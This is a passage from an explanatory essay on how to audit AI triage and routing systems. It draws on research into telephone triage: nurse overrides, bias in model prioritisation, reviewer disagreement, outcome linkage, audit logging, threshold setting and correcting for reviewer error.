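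As with ALLMTS, a decision can follow the rule and still be wrong. In Dutch calls about chest discomfort, as in those about possible strokes, nurses improved on the software by overruling it. Their changes cut the share of patients with a serious heart problem or another life-threatening condition who received too low an urgency from 27% to 14%, according to *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* (2020). An audit that counted every departure from the software as an error would have penalised the nurses for changes that, on balance, made patients safer. The Dutch system's rules rest on expert opinion, which is why the Alkmaar researchers measured outcomes instead, according to *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*.

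A replay is therefore most useful for finding departures from the rule to investigate. The system needs correcting if cases in which it departed from the rule turn out worse than similar cases in which it followed the rule, and the rule needs correcting if they turn out better.

Replays can also help with comparisons between groups. According to *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), observational studies have found that Black and Hispanic patients receive less urgent levels than white patients with the same main complaint. This difference is hard to interpret because access to health care is unequal. People who can't easily see a family doctor may bring milder problems to the emergency department, in which case some of the less urgent levels would be correct. A replay removes part of this difficulty by comparing each patient's level with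 the one the rule gives for that patient's symptoms and vital signs. It can't help if staff took fewer measurements or wrote less down for one group, because it uses the same incomplete record.

### Changing one detail

The auditor can avoid differences between patients by changing only one detail of a case. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, led by the emergency physician Philip Jarrett, with records from two US academic hospitals. The researchers paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival but of whom only one later deteriorated, and asked three open models which should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

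The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor led models to stop choosing the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest figures for any model and hospital, and the results varied a lot between models. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

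Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that gap may not be due to stigma, because the paired phrases differ in more than tone. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients with different medical risks. A clean test of wording would keep the facts the same. Even so, heroin use that day is, if anything, a reason for more concern, so it is still worrying if a model lowers the patient's priority.

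The design's great strength is its use of real outcomes, which let the researchers tell that an added detail had made the answer worse. A test on invented cases may show only that the answer changed. An auditor who copies the method should count changes in both directions and repeat some cases with nothing added, since a model whose choice between two similar patients varies from run to run will sometimes switch away from the sicker one by chance. For a routing policy, the added detail might be that the user often asks about their health or has a history of anxiety. Neither should make the system less likely to check a dose.

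### How triage services review calls

Triage services have long had experienced staff listen to recorded calls and score them. *Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch scoring form with 24 items, 13 of them medical, ten about communication and one about both. Reviewers score each item from 0 (the nurse left out a necessary step) to 4 (no room for improvement). Items include whether the nurse chose the complaint that leads to the highest urgency, asked the essential questions and told the caller when to call back. For each nurse, the researchers randomly chose one highly urgent call, one moderately urgent call and one that ended in advice alone, so that easy calls would not dominate the sample.

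Reviewers often disagreed. Across 114 calls, two reviewers from outside the nurse's service gave an item the same score 45% of the time and came within one point 73% of the time. Reviewers who scored the same call again four weeks later matched their earlier scores only 55% of the time. On the item about whether the nurse judged the urgency correctly, two reviewers matched for 38% of calls. Because more than half of the scores for that item were the maximum, two people scoring at random, but using each score as often as the reviewers did, would match about 37% of the time.

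One reviewer's verdict on one call is therefore weak evidence of whether the nurse judged the urgency correctly. Averages can still be useful, since Smits and colleagues found that differences between nurses explained 19% of the variation in scores. They also cite the agreement between item scores and reviewers' overall impressions of the calls as support for the form, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the same reviewer gave both.

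Reviewers may also favour people like themselves. In the Danish comparison of nurses and doctors, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, beeps hid who had taken each call. Family doctors still rated calls by family doctors more generously than the other assessors did, and the other doctors also favoured their own group. No assessor was a nurse, so the nurses got no such benefit, and the researchers adjusted their comparisons for this. Language models have a similar bias when they check their own work.

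The Danish study also shows how a random sample can miss difficult cases. The researchers excluded people who had called seven or more times in two weeks, calls with language problems and calls that ended early. This was reasonable, since an assessor can't judge a call they can't follow. But an AI audit that drops abandoned conversations and requests in less common languages will probably make the system look better than it is, so the audit should at least count the cases it leaves out.

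### Reviewing incidents without hindsight

After a patient is harmed, services usually review the case for a cause, and reviewers who know the outcome tend to find one. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*, asked experts who did not know the outcomes to assess calls about chest discomfort. The experts rated triage as unsafe in 73.3% of the calls where the service had missed a heart attack or a similar emergency, and in 22.5% of matched calls where it had not. They agreed poorly about which calls were unsafe, with a reliability of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement.

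So experts can recognise a fault in most of the missed cases without knowing the outcome. But they also found fault with more than a fifth of the other calls, so finding a fault after an accident doesn't show that it caused the accident. An AI developer investigating a harmful answer could mix it with similar requests that ended well and hide the outcomes from reviewers. If the reviewers criticise the system's route as often for the requests that ended well as for the harmful one, the developer should look for another cause.

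### Finding out what happened next

Checking decisions against outcomes avoids some of these disagreements. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) linked the records of 40,261 adults who had called NHS 111 in northern England to hospital and death records. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. The service had advised 24,335 callers to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, and 310 of these later died or needed organ support. These missed cases were 1.3% of the callers given that advice but 26% of all the callers who died or needed organ support.

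Repeated contact was also a warning sign in the linked records. Among callers who came to serious harm, those who had contacted the service at least three times had about four times the odds of having first been given a low urgency. The estimate is rough, since only about 25 of the seriously ill callers had called that often, but the researchers passed the finding on to the service. In an AI log, a user soon rephrasing the same question is a similar sign and is easy to detect. Such repeats can't be used to count misses, because people return for many reasons. Smits and colleagues cite a figure of 47% for the share of Dutch callers who made further contact after telephone advice.

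Outcomes depend on whether people follow the advice as well as on the advice itself. *Concordance between 8-1-1 HealthLink BC Emergency iDoctor-in-assistance (HEiDi) virtual physician advice* cites a study of a Canadian nurse line in which only 52.3% of callers told to go to an emergency department immediately did so. If one of the others came to harm, the outcome would look bad even though the advice was good. Most AI developers also can't link users to hospital records, so they may have to settle for asking a random sample of users whether the answer turned out to be right.

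### What an audit record should contain

An auditor can use only what the system kept. Yamin and colleagues could not check how ChatGPT Health had made its decisions in January because that version was no longer available. The record below would allow each of the checks described so far.

| What to log | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The request and any facts the user added later | Rerunning the case and spotting missing facts |
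| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Tracing a change in error rates to its cause |
| The route, the estimated chance of being right and the threshold | Replaying the rule and testing other thresholds |
| Each tool call and exactly what came back | Separating a bad decision to search from a bad search result |
| The final answer, with any warnings | Judging what the user actually received |
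| How much harm a wrong answer could do | Reporting serious cases separately |
| The user's group, if they have agreed to give it | Comparing error rates between groups |
| Repeat questions, complaints and corrections by staff | Choosing extra cases for review |
| Why the case was in the audit, and its chance of selection | Weighting the results |
| Each reviewer's verdict, recorded separately | Measuring disagreement |

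From this record, the developer can report the share of requests needing escalation that the system missed, the share of escalations that were unnecessary, and how often the system escalated by the wrong route, such as searching when it should have asked. Each rate needs a range and the number of cases behind it. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found that many incompletely reported calibration and performance at particular thresholds. A good AUROC is no substitute for these measures, because a system that ranks cases well can still escalate too few of them.

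Developers should calculate the rates separately for serious and minor requests. If 1,000 of the 19,400 requests that needed a tool were about medicines, and the system missed 150 of those, its miss rate for medicines would be 15%, about twice the overall 7.2%. Comparing groups of users takes large samples. The Danish researchers calculated that they needed 435 calls per group to detect a five-percentage-point difference in undertriage. Distinguishing a 2% miss rate among direct answers from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 direct answers from each group.

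### When to change the threshold

Deciding what would justify a change is easier before seeing the results. Suppose the developer allows the system to miss at most 5% of requests in need. The estimate of 7.2% is too high, but its range of roughly 5% to 11% extends down to about that limit. The developer should therefore check more direct answers before concluding that the policy has failed, unless the misses are dangerous enough to act on at once. A single failure on a seeded emergency should prompt an immediate investigation, regardless of the averages.

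When the miss rate is high, the developer can use the logged confidence to check whether the threshold is too low, by counting the misses that a higher one would have caught. Suppose raising the threshold from 80% to 85% would escalate another 4,000 requests and prevent 300 of the 1,400 misses. That is about 13 extra escalations for each mistake prevented, which is worthwhile if a mistake is 20 times as bad as an escalation but not if it is 10 times as bad. If the model gave 95% confidence on most of the misses, a slightly higher threshold would catch few of them. The developer would then do better to recalibrate the model, or to require a lookup for the kinds of question it got wrong, whatever its confidence.

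Changes to the system call for new tests even when the latest audit was good.

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The model | All seeded cases and a saved random sample by both routes, then the threshold, because 80% confidence may mean something different in the new model |
| A search engine, database or other tool | The tool route on saved cases, to see whether it helps as often as before |
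| The instructions or the form of the answer | Seeded cases, sent through the interface that users see |
| The users or what they ask about | A new random sample, because the old base rate no longer applies |

### Privacy and cost

The audit record holds sensitive conversations, and removing names may not make them anonymous. Marincowitz and colleagues replaced patients' identifiers with codes that were the same in every dataset, so they could link records without seeing patients' identities. The data excluded patients who had opted out, and the researchers rounded counts to the nearest five and suppressed small ones. An AI developer could also delete conversations after a fixed period, keeping only the verdicts and a small set of cases saved, with users' consent, for retesting.

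Privacy protections and poor record-keeping can both make unfairness harder to find. Ethnicity was missing for 22% of the NHS callers and for 34% of those who came to serious harm, so Marincowitz and colleagues left it out of their analysis of triage errors.

Rerunning requests for an audit can expose private information or trigger real actions. Suppose the system answered a question about someone's HIV medicine without searching. If an auditor reruns the question with search, it goes to an outside search engine for the first time. Auditors can avoid this by removing personal details first or by searching a stored copy of the documents. They also need simulated versions of tools that take actions, such as sending an email or booking an appointment.

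Reviewers' time is likely to be the largest expense. At ten minutes each, the 1,500 reviews in the worked example would take 250 hours. Halving the range around the miss rate would require reviewing about four times as many direct answers, which would add another 500 hours. A language model can do the first reading more cheaply, as the judge in Wu and colleagues' tests did, but people still have to check a random share of its verdicts, including those on answers it passed.

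### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

When misses are rare, even careful reviewers can distort the count. Suppose they catch 80% of real misses and wrongly flag 2% of sound answers. In the sample of 1,000 direct answers, they would find 16 of the 20 misses and flag about 20 sound answers. Scaling up these 36 flags gives an estimate of about 2,500 misses among the 70,000 direct answers, when the true number is 1,400.

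A second reviewer who looks only at the flagged answers will remove some of the false alarms but can't find the four misses that the first reviewer passed. Some of the unflagged answers need a second review as well. If the developer knows the share $d$ of real misses that reviewers catch and the share $f$ of sound answers that they wrongly flag, there is a correction:

$$\text{true miss rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{d-f}$$

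Here the formula gives (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2%, which is correct. The developer can estimate $d$ and $f$ by adding answers of known quality to the reviewers' queue. If there were only 15 flags, the formula would give a negative miss rate. That would suggest that reviewers make too many errors for a sample of this size to measure such a rare failure.
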